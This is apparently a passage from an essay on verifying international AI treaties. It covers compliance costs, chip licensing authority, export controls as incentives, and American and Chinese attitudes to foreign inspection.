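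Research and testing need money too. Baker and colleagues suggest government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as funders. Current spending on finding flaws looks small for the purpose. Even hardware companies that reward outsiders for reporting serious weaknesses rarely offer more than $100,000, and an intelligence agency could pay far more for the same discovery.

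The slowest option is to build new verification features into AI chips, because the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, engineers might be able to design, build and install separate devices with only several months of focused work, but full-scale verification would probably need at least a year of serious preparation, and perhaps a few. States could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner.

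For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that domestic safety laws might add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times as large. The estimate doesn't carry over to treaty verification, which involves very different work. But a treaty would also bind the rival, and costs that fell equally on both sides would leave the ratio of model sizes unchanged.

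### Who would gain and who would pay

Some verification costs are about the same for a developer of any size. Suppose staff, secure storage and record-keeping cost $5 million a year. A developer with a budget of $1 billion would spend 0.5 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. Large developers also have more engineers to negotiate with inspectors.

A high threshold would spare small developers this expense. Baker and colleagues say that their own limit of thousands of chips could be higher, perhaps hundreds of thousands. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models would need fewer chips, and a treaty would have to lower its threshold to catch them. It would then protect fewer small developers. The draft agreement that requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s would bring inspectors to university laboratories and start-ups too.

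Chipmakers could gain or lose a lot. Replacing insecure chips would cost the owners $120 billion in the example above, but most of that would be revenue for whoever made the new ones. Building features into the chips would require cooperation from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and better security can mean slower chips and later releases. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that it was very hard to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. Makers of gaming hardware might also be affected. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a strict agreement might have to regulate them or limit their AI performance.

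Projects that publish their weights have less to lose from inspection, because inspectors can test the model without a sealed room or a zero-knowledge proof. But these projects would find rules on deployment harder to satisfy. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't declare where it runs or guarantee that its safeguards stay in place. Negotiators who wanted to control deployment might therefore require approval before publication, or prohibit publication above some level of ability, and either rule could stop the most easily inspected projects first.

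States without their own chips would have little say over the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties could use their export controls and energy policies to steer AI chips toward cooperative states. A country with weak intelligence services might also have to trust the United States and China to watch each other. In return, an agreement could promise such countries access to advanced models. Verification would then help them by confirming that the answers they received came from the promised model and that the developer wasn't keeping a better one for itself.

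### Leaks, lost innovation and concentrated power

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. To guard against leaks, they would first have both sides examine the design of the monitoring equipment, which should be as simple as possible, and scan the finished devices for anything added. The prover would also limit how much data each device could send.

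Innovation would suffer most if developers needed permission for ordinary experiments. The main safeguard is again to limit checks to large-scale computing.

The danger of concentrated power is greatest when chips need a current licence to run at full speed. If one government issued all the licences, it could cripple another country's industry during an unrelated dispute.

*Verification for International AI Governance* compares several ways of sharing that authority. If the country that owns the chips issues its own licences, the other side can monitor each one but can't withhold any. This prevents blackmail, but the owner can leave the agreement without losing its computing. If the other side issues the licences, the owner risks losing its computing if it leaves, but the other side gains the power to shut the chips down. Several countries could also share the authority. If all five members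 of a group had to sign every licence, any one of them could block it, whereas if three signatures were enough, blocking it would take three refusals. Cryptography can enforce either rule, but the parties still have to choose the members.

Some tools may be too dangerous to develop even if they would help. Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews with staff more informative, but decline to recommend work on them because they could be abused.

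### Does being verified pay?

The second premise of the argument about AI design was that developers gain something they want by being verified. One possible reward is permission to buy restricted chips. Baker and colleagues point out that American export controls on advanced chips cover more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses along with military ones. If verifiers could confirm how exported chips were used, the United States could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules, and its companies could sell more chips.

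The seller would gain, since 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would bring in $3 billion, and monitoring at 1 percent of the hardware's cost would take $30 million. The foreign buyer would gain too, if the chips were better than what it could get elsewhere. American model developers might oppose the arrangement because it would strengthen their competitors. China's interest would also depend on its own chip industry, which Bessent gave in November as the reason for the small number of Chinese orders for the H200. Washington doesn't currently offer this bargain. The chip-location bill before Congress would add checks to help enforce the export controls without relaxing them.

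Customers could reward developers more directly. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that without verification, AI services that handle sensitive personal, business or government data may never reach their full potential. A foreign hospital, for example, might pay extra for proof that its patients' records went only to the declared program. That would give developers a reason to adopt attestation and keep good records even without a treaty. The proof wouldn't require anyone to understand how the model reasons.

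Other incentives discourage openness. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a closed state with many secrets near its AI facilities loses more from the same inspection than an open one. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore advises governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. A state that wanted an excuse to refuse inspectors could instead put them close together. It could also keep its systems opaque to hide whether it has a lead. The premise thus looks sound for chip exporters and companies that sell to cautious customers, weaker for a leading developer, and weakest for an army, whose systems a treaty might most need to cover.

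### American and Chinese attitudes to inspection

Each government has worried that regulating AI would put it behind the other. Baker and colleagues quote American legislators who argued in 2024 that overly aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". They found that as China retreated from stricter AI safety proposals, participants in Chinese debates similarly argued that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

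Xi has called for closer coordination and Kratsios has warned against global governance, but neither statement settles whether their governments would admit foreign inspectors. IFP, an American think tank, considers some preparation justified, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. It also warns against deciding lightly to slow AI, given the benefits of more advanced systems.

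*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* notes that the IAEA already carries out treaty-based inspections in China, alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies within Party-led ministries. The paper describes true regulatory independence as unrealistic in China, but competence, transparency and oversight as achievable, and it suggests the nuclear arrangement as a precedent for AI. The precedent is imperfect because civilian nuclear plants are fairly isolated from other military and industrial secrets, whereas an AI data centre may serve banks, ministries and the armed forces at the same time.

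*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if the United States first slowed its own AI development and offered a reciprocal audit, China would have strong incentives to accept. This is a prediction about Chinese interests rather than a report of Chinese policy.

Joint research would require much less trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification methods may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. The risks include helping a rival catch up, leaking sensitive information and giving someone a chance to hide a backdoor in jointly built equipment.

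These risks are smaller for simple devices. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do this partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A network tap that only hashes data might be simple enough to share in the same way, but a modern AI chip would not be, because it has billions of components and a closely guarded design.
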